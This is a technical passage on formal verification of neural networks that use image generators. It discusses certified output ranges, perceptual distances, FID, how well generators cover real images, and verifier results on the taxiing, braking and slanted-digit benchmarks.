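The ranges also show how much an autoencoder's output can vary. In *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020) computed two ranges for every output pixel of a small MNIST autoencoder. The outer range contains every value the pixel can take, as in ordinary bound propagation. The inner range contains only values the pixel does take. Their method passes a zonotope through the network and splits it wherever ReLUs bend it. It then encloses each part in a new zonotope for the outer range,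 or fits one inside the part for the inner range. The number of parts can double with every neuron, so they kept at most 1,000.

If the inner range extends beyond the permitted range, the property is false, and no search for counterexamples is needed. If the outer range fits inside the permitted range, the property is true. Otherwise, the two ranges leave the property undecided.

When each input pixel could change by 0.001, the inner and outer ranges had similar widths, so both were close to the true range. Kopetzki and Günnemann also ran a billion input images through the network, with each pixel set at random to its highest or lowest allowed value. The resulting ranges were only about half as wide as the inner ones. An output pixel reaches its extreme only if nearly all the input pixels change in the right direction, which almost never happens at random. Estimating the ranges from these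 samples would have made the autoencoder look about twice as stable as it is.

Those proofs cover tiny changes to the input image, and the permitted output range still has to be chosen. In some applications, physical requirements can determine that range. Pal and Johnson (2022), in *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*, verified an autoencoder that cleans up sensor readings before they reach a controller. Each signal has 100 time samples, and the fault is a single brief spike. The output is compared with the signal without the spike, and the controller's tolerance determines how far the two may differ.

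With a tolerance of ±0.0389, the bounds on the cleaned signal stayed within the limits at all 100 samples. With ±0.0233, they stayed within the limits at only 95. Pal and Johnson report this share along with the largest deviation divided by the tolerance, which was about 1.55. Together, the two measures are more informative than reporting only that the check failed, because they show at how many samples the bounds exceed the limits and by how much.

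The share of outputs that stay within their limits is a poor measure for images. If 95% of the pixels in a digit stay within their limits, the other 39 are unrestricted, which is nearly enough to erase the thin 1. Images also have no controller that determines how much error is acceptable. A person might not notice a change of 0.1 in every pixel of the grass in a photograph but would notice it along the edge of a face.

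### Distances closer to human perception

Researchers have tried to replace pixel differences with distances that follow human judgement. LPIPS, a common such distance, runs two images through a trained image network and adds up the weighted squared differences between their activations. It is much more likely than squared error to rate a slightly shifted image of the digit 1 as similar to the original, but to prove a limit on LPIPS, a verifier would also have to bound the extra network.

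Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, avoid bounding either network by using samples. For a latent vector *z* their method works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to *z* many times and generate an image from each noisy vector.
2. Return the image that has the smallest median distance to the others. This is the output of a new "smoothed" generator, which replaces the original one.
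3. Draw fresh noisy vectors and find a radius *R* around the returned image that contains a large share of the new images. If the guarantee is to cover latent vectors up to σ away, the share has to be somewhat above 84%. A known result about Gaussian noise then ensures that, around any of those vectors, more than half of the images still lie within *R*.
4. Take any such vector *z*′. More than half of the images around it lie near the output for *z*, and at least half lie near the output for *z*′. The two groups must share an image, which limits the distance between the two outputs.

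The limit would be 2*R* with exact calculations, but choosing the central image from the samples raises it to 3*R*. For LPIPS the limit is 10*R*, because LPIPS uses squared differences, which don't obey the triangle inequality (the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route). The guarantee holds with 99% probability over the random draws.

Kumar and Goldstein applied the method to BigGAN, with 128 latent numbers and images of 128 by 128 pixels. For fifty random latent vectors, they certified radii from 0.01 to 0.05. A vector of 128 standard Gaussian numbers typically has a length of about 11.3, so even the largest radius is less than half a percent of that length. Each vector took about three minutes on one graphics card, because the method needs thousands of generated images. The smoothed images looked much like the originals. Kumar and Goldstein also certified small autoencoders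 using total variation distance, which compares how brightness changes from one pixel to the next and so treats an image and a uniformly brighter copy of it as identical.

Such a guarantee compares the generator's images with its own output at a central latent vector *z*. If a smoothed generator draws a smudge at *z*, it is certified to draw something close to that smudge at nearby latent vectors. The guarantee therefore becomes useful when a person inspects the central image. If they approve it and the certified distance is small enough to rule out visible faults, the approval extends to every latent vector within the radius. Finding how small that distance must be again requires experiments with people, and a certified limit inflated by a factor of ten will often be too large.

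Sampling is unnecessary if the distance itself is stable by construction. A network is 1-Lipschitz if moving its input by some length never moves its output by more than that length. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built a perceptual distance from such a network *f*, whose outputs have length 1:

**d(x, y) = 1 − f(x)·f(y)**

If a change δ turns *x* into *x* + δ, the distance changes by (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* + δ))·*f*(*y*). Since *f*(*y*) has length 1 and *f* is 1-Lipschitz, the size of this change is at most the length of δ. The guarantee holds with certainty and requires almost no computation beyond running the network.

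The guarantee does reduce accuracy. Ghazanfari and colleagues used a test in which people had seen a reference image and two variants and chosen the more similar variant. DreamSim, a leading perceptual distance, agreed with people's choices 96.2% of the time, and LipSim agreed 85.6%. A search for the worst change of length 2 to the reference cut DreamSim's agreement to 0.9% and LipSim's to 72.2%. LipSim's choice could be proven right less often, for 35% of the test with changes of length up to 0.28 and 11% with changes up to 0.42. Training with a wider margin raised these figures to 45% and 23% but lowered agreement on unchanged images to 82.9%.

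LipSim could turn a limit on pixel error into a limit on perceptual distance. If a verifier proves that every image from *Z* is within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from a reference image, the perceptual distance from that reference is also at most 0.5. But the perceptual distance never exceeds 2, so the limit proved for the digit decoder, a squared error of 40.97 or a Euclidean distance of 6.4, is far too loose to restrict it.

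### Building the limit into the generator

The same idea works on the generator. If a decoder has a Lipschitz constant *L*, moving the latent vector by a length ε moves the image by at most *L*ε. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) derived a lower bound on how much an input image must change to move a VAE's reconstruction by more than a chosen amount. The bound depends on the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder, and they controlled these constants when training their VAEs. The user can therefore choose a level of robustness before training and doesn't need a separate proof for each image afterwards.

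A small Lipschitz constant *L* makes a decoder more stable but limits how much its images can vary. Two digit images that are 6.4 apart need latent vectors at least 6.4/*L* apart. With 32 standard Gaussian latent numbers, two random vectors are typically about 8 apart, so a decoder with *L* below 0.8 could not usually draw two such digits from two random vectors.

### Certified scores for image quality

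All these distances need a reference image, and a generator that invents images has none. No-reference quality scorers are networks trained to predict how people would rate a single image, so they don't need a reference. Of all the conditions on an image, a limit on such a score comes closest to requiring realism, but generators can learn to get good scores for poor images, as they do with other automatic evaluators.

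Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic BIQA*, defend the scorer with median smoothing. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, scores each noisy copy and reports the median. The median can't move far when the image changes slightly. For any change of length up to ε, it stays between two percentiles of the original scores:

**lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)**

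Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ gives the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below a value. If ε equals σ, the percentiles are the 16th and the 84th. If the scores at those percentiles are 61 and 68 for some image, the smoothed score of every image within σ of it lies between 61 and 68, apart from a small allowance for sampling error.

Noise also hides the blur and compression marks that a quality scorer has to detect. Shumitskaya and colleagues therefore trained a small network to remove the noise before scoring. They trained it to restore the pixels, to keep the scorer's output close to its original value, and to rank images in the same order as people do.

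*FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) adds the noise to the features, the numbers that the scorer computes from the image before its final layers, instead of to the image. The image therefore goes through the large part of the network only once. The table gives the results for three no-reference scorers on about 10,000 photographs. The correlations compare the ranking by score with the ranking by human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

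| Method | Correlation, noise 0.1 | Correlation, noise 0.25 | Correlation, noise 0.5 | Time per image with limits | Time per image, score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing of the image | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 4.2 s | 3.8 s |
| The same with the 2024 noise remover | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.9 s | 7.4 s |
| Smoothing of the features | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 6.9 s | 0.033 s |

The three columns report different guarantees. Noise of 0.5 on every pixel protects against changes of a different size than noise of 0.5 on each of 512 features, so part of the advantage may come from a weaker guarantee.

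The 2025 guarantee also has a gap, because its radius for the image is only an estimate. The limits on the score follow from median smoothing as long as the features move by no more than the noise level. The method converts this into a limit on changes to the image by dividing the noise level by the largest slope of the feature network at that image. This would be exact if the network were linear, but otherwise the radius can be too large. For example, a feature equal to *x*² has a slope of 0.2 at *x* = 0.1, so a noise level of 0.1 gives a radius of 0.5. At *x* = 0.6, the edge of that radius, the feature has risen from 0.01 to 0.36, a change of 0.35, which exceeds the noise level. A proof would need a limit on the slope throughout the neighbourhood instead of the slope at one point.

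The method works better as a practical defence. In a test on 100 photographs, a gradient attack larger than the stated radius raised an undefended network's score by up to 60%, while the smoothed version's score fell. The method gives no limits for about 1.5% of images.

The limits for both scorers cover small changes around one image, whereas a generator needs limits that cover a set of latent vectors. The theorem behind median smoothing applies to any function that outputs one number, so it also covers a generator followed by a scorer, with the noise added to the latent vector. This would limit the median score of the images generated around each vector in the set, but not the score of the image generated from the vector itself, so an isolated bad image could go unnoticed.

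### Measures of a whole distribution

Every guarantee up to this point concerns one image or its neighbours. Developers usually judge a generator by its whole output, most often with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image classifier called Inception turns each image into 2,048 features. FID summarises the features of the real images by their means μ₁ and their covariances Σ₁, which record how each pair of features varies together, and summarises the generated images in the same way by μ₂ and Σ₂. The distance is

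**FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)**

where Tr adds up the diagonal of the table. With one feature it reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 has lost half the variation, and its FID is 1. A generator with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 has the right variation but shifts every image, and its FID is also 1. A single number cannot separate poor variety from poor realism.

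A verifier is badly suited to bounding FID because it bounds the output for every latent vector in a set, while FID depends on averages over all random draws, including about two million different covariances. In principle, a verifier could bound the features in many small latent boxes. Li and colleagues did this for a single probability, but their bounds could already be loose with nine inputs.

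People therefore estimate FID from samples. The estimate tends to be too high, because two finite samples from the same distribution almost never have exactly the same means. If each feature had a variance of 1 and both samples contained 50,000 images, the difference in means alone would add about 0.08 to a perfect generator's FID. With 2,000 images each, it would add about 2, so FIDs computed from different numbers of images are not comparable.

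FID combines realism and variety in one score, while precision and recall measure them separately. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) defines a ball around each real image in feature space, reaching to one of its nearest real neighbours. Precision, the measure of realism, is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall, the measure of variety, is the share of real images that fall inside balls built the same way around the generated images.

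Part of precision can be stated as a property for a verifier to prove. Once the real images and the balls are fixed, the statement "every image from *Z* falls inside this ball" is a limit on a squared distance, like the one for the digit decoder, but between features instead of pixels. Proving it would show that every image generated from a latent box resembles one particular real image, as measured by the feature network. The verifier would have to bound that network too, and Inception is far larger than the digit decoder, which took up to seven hours per digit to verify. Recall can't be stated this way, because it depends on whether the generator can produce an image near each real one.

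Even an exact FID might not match how people judge image quality. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues found that the features FID uses are very close to Inception's class labels. Selecting generated images so that their predicted classes matched those of the real images lowered FID substantially without improving the images. They also describe a generator whose FID was comparable to that of the GAN StyleGAN2, although people rated its images as worse.

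*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 measures with human judgements of how realistic generated images look, collected in a large experiment. None of the measures correlated strongly with the human judgements. People found images from diffusion models more realistic than their FID scores would predict, and differences in variety didn't explain the discrepancy. One cause was the use of features from the Inception network. Features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, gave a better evaluation. A proof about distances between features would have the same weakness, so the choice of feature network matters at least as much as the tightness of the bounds.

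## Using a generator to describe real images: coverage and realism

A generator can replace a camera as the source of images, as in the competition's taxiing problem. The proof is then about the second network, such as a classifier or a steering network, and the generator only supplies its inputs.

Image quality is therefore an assumption of the proof. The user has to test it separately, and the tests are usually much weaker than the proof.

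### Unreal images and missing images

Let *R* be the set of real images that the second network will receive in use, and *A* the set of images that it handles correctly. The certificate proves *G*[*Z*] ⊆ *A*, but the user wants *R* ⊆ *A*. This follows from the certificate if *R* ⊆ *G*[*Z*], that is, if the generator can produce every image in *R* from some latent vector in *Z*.

Missing real images are a more dangerous fault in *G*[*Z*] than unreal ones. If real images are missing, the proof can succeed while the network fails on those images, and nothing in the verifier's output will show it. An unreal image may make the proof fail, which wastes time, but the user can see the problem by decoding the counterexample.

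Strictly speaking, nearly all real images are missing, because camera noise alone moves almost every photograph away from the images that a generator with few inputs can produce. The practical question is how far off they are. If every real image lies within a distance *r* of some generated image, then this stronger property covers them all:

**for all *z* in *Z* and all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ *r*, *C*(*G*(*z*) + δ) = 7**

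The generator that draws (*z*, *z*/2) for *z* between 0.4 and 0.8 has a classifier that outputs A when the first pixel is brighter. The generated image closest to the border between A and B is (0.4, 0.2), about 0.14 away, so the stronger property holds for *r* up to 0.14. If a camera delivers (0.5, 0.55), the classifier labels it B, and the nearest generated image is (0.62, 0.31), at a distance of 0.27. Nobody could tell from the original certificate that such an image exists, but measuring the distance shows that it is greater than 0.14, so the image lies outside the guarantee.

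Proving the stronger property adds one input per pixel to the verification problem, which removes much of the benefit of a short latent vector. Most projects therefore prove the simpler property and either measure the distance separately or don't measure it.

### Generators that take physical quantities

When the generator's inputs are physical quantities, the right answer for every image is known in advance, so a proof can establish accuracy as well as consistency. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, verified a network *P* that estimates a vehicle's distance from a lane marking. They collected 10,000 images in a driving simulator and reduced each one to a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels. They then trained a decoder to draw the picture from the distance *d* and the angle θ between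 the vehicle and the line. For each cell of a grid over *d* and θ, the property was:

**for all (*d*, θ) in the cell, |*P*(*G*(*d*, θ)) − *d*| < 0.25 metres**

In 208 hours, the verifier proved the property for 218 of 400 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. Each counterexample is a position and an angle, so anyone with the simulator can put the vehicle there, take the actual picture and see whether the network fails on that too. This check separates the network's faults from the decoder's.

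The decoder's pictures had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.823 to the originals. SSIM compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. The figure comes from the images used to train the decoder, so it does not show how well the decoder draws positions between those in the images. Because it is an average, it also does not show how poor the worst picture is. The distance network learned from the same 10,000 images, so the two networks may have the same gaps.

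This decoder draws one picture for each position, so the 218 proofs cover no variation in wear or lighting. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added breaks of varying width to the line and one latent number to represent them. They had to keep the encoder small, because otherwise the latent number also affected the position of the line. With a looser tolerance of 0.5 metres, the verifier verified 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88. The 242 cells covered latent values from −0.1 to 0.1, and the latent number falls in that range only 8% of the time if it follows the usual standard Gaussian.

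The taxiing problem comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021). The images came from a flight simulator. Cai and colleagues note that the originals were in colour at 200 by 360 pixels, and that Katz and colleagues reduced them to greyscale at 8 by 16 pixels. The controller takes images of that size, so the reduction does not create a mismatch between the proof and the controller.

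Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional GAN, then replaced it with a simpler network that their verifier could handle. When they trained the replacement against the GAN's discriminator, it drew only views from between the painted dashes of the centre line. This is an example of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. The network did draw the dashes when it was trained to copy the GAN's output instead.

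To compare the two generators, Katz and colleagues computed the Euclidean distance from each training image to the closest image that each generator can produce. They used a verifier, which finds the true minimum to within a small tolerance, whereas a gradient search might miss the closest image. The share of real images within a chosen distance measures coverage. A distance of 1 could mean that a single pixel changed from white to black, or that all 128 pixels are off by about 0.09. The collapsed generator did clearly worse, and its worst case lacked large parts of a dash. The other generator's worst case had an edge line at a slightly wrong angle, for an aircraft near the limit of the range of positions.

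This is a good way to measure coverage, but the choice of images weakens the result. A generator that memorised its training images would have a distance of zero to all of them and could still miss every image in between. All 10,000 images also came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, so the measurement is weak evidence about other runways. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

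The generator often drew artefacts when a latent number was close to −1 or 1, so Katz and colleagues restricted both latent numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8. During training, these numbers were drawn evenly from −1 to 1, so the restriction removes 36% of the generator's normal output. They measured the distances again and found little change. This check was essential because any restriction that removes unrealistic images may also remove realistic ones.

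They also compared the controller's estimates of position and heading on real and generated images, and the errors had a similar spread. This comparison complements the pixel distance, because a small error in the angle of the edge line may affect the steering more than a larger error in the grass.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested the same generator on images outside its training set. They also tested two GANs that Cai and colleagues had used to verify an emergency braking system for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. They compared these generators with their own small decoders, which they call world models. The table gives the root mean square error over pixels.

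| Task | Generator | Parameters | Error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Network of Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey images | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey images | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour images | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour images | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

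The braking GANs get the average brightness of the scene about right but lose its structure. Akinwande and colleagues still completed a verification with the grey GAN. They divided the car's possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, proved 6,536 safe and found failures in the other 3,464. But the GAN's images have an SSIM of only 0.449, so it is doubtful that the results apply to a car with a real camera.

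In Akinwande and colleagues' own decoders, the latent numbers stand for physical conditions such as lighting. These numbers can only rescale and shift whole channels of the image near the end of the decoder, so they change the scene's appearance, while the car's state determines its geometry. A box of latent vectors therefore corresponds to a stated range of conditions, which an outsider can judge. Akinwande and colleagues used only simulated frames and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the decoder to the camera.

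### Learning the changes from examples

Many real changes to an image are hard to describe with a physical quantity. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn such changes from pairs of images, an original *x* and a changed version, such as the same scene in different light. Their decoder takes *x* and a latent vector *z*, and the allowed images are all *G*(*x*, *z*) with *z* in a ball of radius ε. The competition's slanted digits have the same structure.

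Wong and Kolter judge the learned set with two measures. The first is coverage, meaning how closely some *z* in the ball can reproduce the changed image in each pair. The second is how probable the changed image is when *z* is drawn at random from the ball, because a set could contain the right image in a region that random draws almost never reach. They prove that a conditional VAE satisfies both if training goes well enough. The theorem covers only the kinds of change in the example pairs, so it guarantees nothing about fog for a set learned from changes in lighting. Enlarging ε also always improves the first measure, since a bigger ball contains more images, but some of the added images may be unreal.

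Decoders of this kind usually end with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. The verifier has to bound this sigmoid for every pixel because the classifier comes after it. The verifier can leave out the classifier's own final squashing step, which does not change which score is highest.

Suppose the input to a pixel's sigmoid ranges from −4 to 4. The straight line that starts on the curve at −4 and touches it again at about 1.5 is a valid upper bound on the pixel's brightness. At an input of −1.5, the true brightness is 0.18, but the line allows up to 0.38. With errors like this in hundreds of pixels, the verifier may reject a pipeline because of an image that the decoder cannot produce.

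A chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* on real-world shifts deals with this by refining the limits only where they cause trouble, a method known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Enclose each sigmoid between simple limits and run the verifier. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, take the latent vector that the verifier suggests as a counterexample and run it through the real pipeline. If the label is wrong there too, the property is false.
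3. If the label is right, the counterexample exists only because the limits are loose. Find sigmoids whose supposed output differs from the real one, and add a bend to their limits at that point, so that the limits close in on the curve and exclude the false value.
4. Repeat.

In the example, a bend at −1.5 lowers the limit there from 0.38 to nearly 0.18. Each bend adds cases for the verifier to consider, and the method limits their number by adding bends only where a false counterexample appeared.

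*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* introduces GCert, a system that avoids the sigmoid. Its generators end in ReLU(1 − ReLU(*v*)), a straight ramp between 0 and 1 with flat ends, which a complete verifier can handle exactly. The sigmoid has to be replaced before training, because changing the last layer of a trained generator would produce a different generator.

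To find latent directions that each change one feature, GCert examines how every pixel responds to small movements of the latent vector and extracts perpendicular directions that account for the visible changes. For photographs of celebrities, it found about 35. To make the changes gradual, GCert adds a training term that penalises the generator if the image at a point between two latent vectors is far from a weighted blend of the images at those two vectors. GCert also keeps the original training objective, which is necessary because a pixel-by-pixel blend of two faces is not a realistic image.

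The GCert paper tested whether the changes were gradual by sampling points between pairs of images that differed by a known rotation, shift, scaling or shear. In all 10,000 checks, the image in between stayed within the range set by the two ends. This supports the assumption, but the claim that a latent line contains every rotated image and nothing else depends on the property holding exactly everywhere.

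Comparing GCert with DeepG, an earlier tool, shows why coverage matters. DeepG uses the formula for rotation to compute a range for each pixel that covers every rotation of a digit by up to 30 degrees. Its ranges had an average width of 0.120, compared with 0.075 for GCert's. The GCert team treats the narrower ranges as more precise, which is correct for the images that the generator draws, but a generator that missed some true rotations would also have narrower ranges. Because rotation has a formula, one can check for missed rotations by rotating real digits and testing whether their pixels fall inside GCert's ranges.

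No such formula exists for rain and fog. The team trained generators to add weather to driving photographs, then tried to prove that the added weather did not change a steering network's decision. The proof succeeded for 96.2% of 500 photographs in light fog and 61.7% in heavy fog. Some failures may come from loose bounds. The successes apply to fog as the generator renders it, and GCert cannot certify a change that was absent from the generator's training images.

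### Proofs that leave out the image

One way to avoid the problems caused by unrealistic images is to verify the classifier without generating images. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents AuditAI, a system in which a generator and a classifier share one latent space. An encoder turns an image into a latent vector, and a small five-layer classifier predicts the label directly from that vector. The verifier only has to bound this classifier over a range of latent vectors, so the generator's blur cannot affect the proof and the image size no longer affects the amount of computation.

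The proof now depends on the encoder. Suppose a certificate covers a change in only the latent number for pose. It does not apply to a real photograph of the same person with the head turned if that photograph's encoding also differs in other latent numbers. However, a user can check whether the certificate applies by encoding the photograph, which is much quicker than searching for the nearest generated image.

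AuditAI's check at deployment is looser than that. The verifier proves a separate range around the encoding of each training image. The system then combines these into one range for that latent number, from the average lower end minus one standard deviation to the average upper end plus one standard deviation. If the proofs cover 0 to 1 for one image and 4 to 5 for another, the combined range is 0 to 5, so a new image at 2.5 passes the check although no proof covers it.

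Bharadhwaj and colleagues also asked how far one can move in latent space before the images stop looking real. They showed online workers pairs of chest X-rays, one real and one generated, and asked which was real, collecting 2,000 judgements for each size of latent range. For ranges up to ε = 1.0, the workers were right about half the time, as if guessing. From ε = 4.0 they were right more than 70% of the time, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that results for such ranges should not be reported to users. The share of test images without a proof of the correct label also rose with the size of the range, and for pneumonia it was 2% at ε = 0.5, 12% at 1.0 and 51% at 4.0.

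This is a sensible way to set the size of a latent set because it bases ε on what people can see. But the workers were members of the public, and a radiologist might notice faults that they missed. The study also tests only realism, so a generator that never produced images of a rare kind of pneumonia could pass it.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tested images from outside the generator. They changed the brightness of photographs directly in the pixels and found that 96 of 1,000 images with a certificate were still open to attack. They regard this as a sign that the certificates carry over to real changes, although the guarantee did not carry over for those 96 images. The true number may be lower, because they identified the vulnerable images with an incomplete method.

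Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, also keep the decoder out of the proof, but they start from an existing classifier. They divide it into early layers, which turn an image into features, and later layers, which turn the features into a label. An extra invertible layer turns the features into a latent vector. To verify a latent set, they run the invertible layer backwards to recover the features and then bound the outputs of the later layers. Because the layer is invertible, the calculation includes every feature vector that maps into the set. The proof therefore covers any real image whose encoding falls in the set, even if a decoder would reproduce that image badly.

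The experiment compared the new method with the usual pipeline on a classifier that labels faces by gender. Each of the 100 problems was a line between the encodings of a face and its mirror image. The table gives the results for three decoders of increasing size and for two versions of the new method, one of which includes more of the classifier's layers in the proof.

| Method | FID of decoded images (lower is better) | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
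|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 219 | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| Deeper decoder | 107 | 64 | 29 | 7 |
| ResNet-18 decoder | 90 | 0 | 42 | 58 |
| Invertible layer, one layer of activations | 114 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Invertible layer, four layers of activations | 102 | 91 | 9 | 0 |

The verifier proved nothing with the decoder that produced the best images. The invertible method does much better, partly because its proofs pass through fewer layers. But the two methods also verify different sets, one a line through feature space and the other a line of decoded faces. The table therefore can't show how many of the small decoder's 39 counterexamples are classifier faults and how many come from blurred faces.

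The new method's counterexamples are latent vectors with no image attached, so Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded them and ran the images through the whole classifier. Only 34% of the faces were still misclassified, compared with 85% of the traffic signs. A short search near each of the others usually found a real counterexample, which raised the shares to 100% for faces and 92% for traffic signs.

They also checked coverage by taking lines that represent a change of pose, making real images of the poses in between, encoding them and measuring how far the encodings lay from the line. For most lines, the distances were small compared with those in an untrained latent space. This directly tests whether a line contains the poses it is meant to contain, and a user can run the test on any pipeline with an encoder if images of the intermediate poses are available.

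The choice of generator also affects measurements of robustness. When Hanspal and Lomuscio attacked the same face classifier by searching along latent lines, its accuracy was 64% to 69% through the three decoders and 87% to 91% through the invertible layers. *GREAT Score* averages a guaranteed margin over generated images, and its ranking of classifiers agreed better with a ranking from strong attacks on real test images when the generator had a higher Inception Score. Reports of robustness measured on generated images should therefore always name the generator.

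### Generators with known probabilities

Flow models, unlike GANs, let a user compute directly whether the model can produce a particular real image and how probable that image is. A flow model is an invertible network with as many latent numbers as the image has pixels, so every image has exactly one latent vector. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) presents a flow model designed for use with verifiers.

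Their network is linear within each region of its inputs, and it stretches volume by the same factor *c* everywhere. If *p*(*z*) is the probability density of a latent vector, the density of its image *x* is

***p*(*x*) = *p*(*z*) / *c***

Because *c* is constant, more probable latent vectors always give more probable images. The latent density falls as the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *z* grows, so the most probable 90% of the model's images come from the latent vectors whose sum is below some limit. A verifier can express this set exactly with linear conditions.

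The user can also set the limit from data, by running held-out real images backwards through the flow, computing the sum for each one, and choosing the limit so that 90% fall below it. A certificate for the set within that limit covers those 90% exactly, so the user can measure coverage by counting images, without searching for the nearest generated image to each one.

Realism is harder to achieve than coverage. Abu Zaid and colleagues tested a flow trained on handwritten zeros by running real zeros backwards through it and comparing the results with the intended latent distribution. The sums matched well, so the set contains about the right share of real zeros, but the directions did not. In a symmetric distribution, each latent number should be positive as often as negative, but only about half of the 784 passed that test, and the directions failed a second test completely. Real zeros occupy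 only some directions, and the images from the others are probably unrealistic. The set therefore has good coverage, but a classifier may fail on it only because of unrealistic images.

The verification covered less than 1% of the intended set, because the verifier behaved erratically on the full set and they restricted the proof to a small box. They required the classifier to give the same label to an image from the flow and to any image within a small distance of it, which is the stronger property with *r* described above. For a distance of 0.001, the proof took 3.7 seconds. That is faster than checking about 160 images one at a time, but it gives up the coverage that the flow provides.

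### Checking a generator before relying on it

A user who plans to trust a generator can carry out the following checks with ordinary tools:

1. Set aside real images before training the generator. They should come from different occasions than the training images, such as another runway or another day, because neighbouring frames of one recording are nearly identical.
2. For each of these images, search for the closest image that the generator can produce from the latent set *Z* in the property. Searching the whole latent space would credit the certificate with images that it does not cover. A gradient search is enough, since it can only overstate the distance.
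3. Report the largest distance and the share of images beyond a chosen distance *r*, as well as the average. If 99 images have a distance of 0.2 and one has a distance of 5, the average is about 0.25 and hides the failure. Look at the worst cases and find out what they have in common.
4. Run the second network on each real image and on its closest generated image. If the answers often differ, the generator is leaving out something that the network uses, even if the distances are small.
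5. Show people generated images from the edges of *Z* mixed with real ones. If the edges look wrong, shrink *Z* and repeat the search for the closest images.
6. Test the second network directly on the real images that lie beyond *r*. The certificate does not cover them. If the network's error rate is much higher there than on the rest, the generator has left out the difficult cases, and the certificate should not count as evidence for conditions in which such images occur.

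## What stops verification from reaching large generators

Three problem sets in the 2026 competition contain an image generator: the cars, the slanted digits and the taxiing aircraft. The table gives the results Ladner and colleagues report for nine of the tools. Each cell shows how many properties the tool proved and how many it disproved with a counterexample. The last column instead gives the tool's number of wrong answers across all 24 main problem sets.

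| Tool | Cars (21 problems) | Slanted digits (72) | Taxiing (60) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 8 + 12 | 64 + 8 | 59 + 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 8 + 12 | 64 + 8 | 59 + 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 8 + 11 | 64 + 8 | 59 + 1 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 + 12 | 64 + 8 | 59 + 1 | 94 |
| CORA | 0 + 7 | 64 + 8 | 59 + 1 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 + 11 | 49 + 8 | 59 + 1 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 + 6 | 64 + 8 | 53 + 1 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | none | 53 + 8 | 14 + 1 | 14 |
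| SobolBox (unsound) | 9 + 10 | 0 + 8 | 59 + 1 | 2 |

The digit problems date from 2023 and the taxiing problems from 2024, and both are now too easy to separate the leading tools. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools in 2025, and the 2026 ranking had 13. Of these three problem sets, CORA attempted only the digits in 2025. In 2026 it attempted all three and settled every digit and taxiing problem, but it could not prove any of the car properties.

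The car problems use eight networks with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, including those of the discriminator. The images are 32 or 64 pixels wide. The property limits only the estimated distance, not the realism of the image.

These problems are easier than their parameter counts suggest. The car generator has five inputs and the taxiing network four. The digit network has 792, but 784 of them are the pixels of the original digit, which are fixed within each problem, so only eight vary. The inputs also stay within small ranges. A verifier can therefore split the latent set into smaller and smaller pieces until its bounds are tight enough. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved only 14 of the 59 true taxiing properties, while eight sound tools that can split proved all of them. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, although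 some of those properties let only one pixel vary.

### The largest generator with a proof

Ladner and colleagues do not report which network each of the eight car proofs covers, so the network with 68 million parameters may not be among them. The largest image generator with both a proof and a known size appears to be a GAN that Cai and colleagues used to verify their emergency braking system. Akinwande and colleagues counted 3.86 million parameters in it. It produces colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each.

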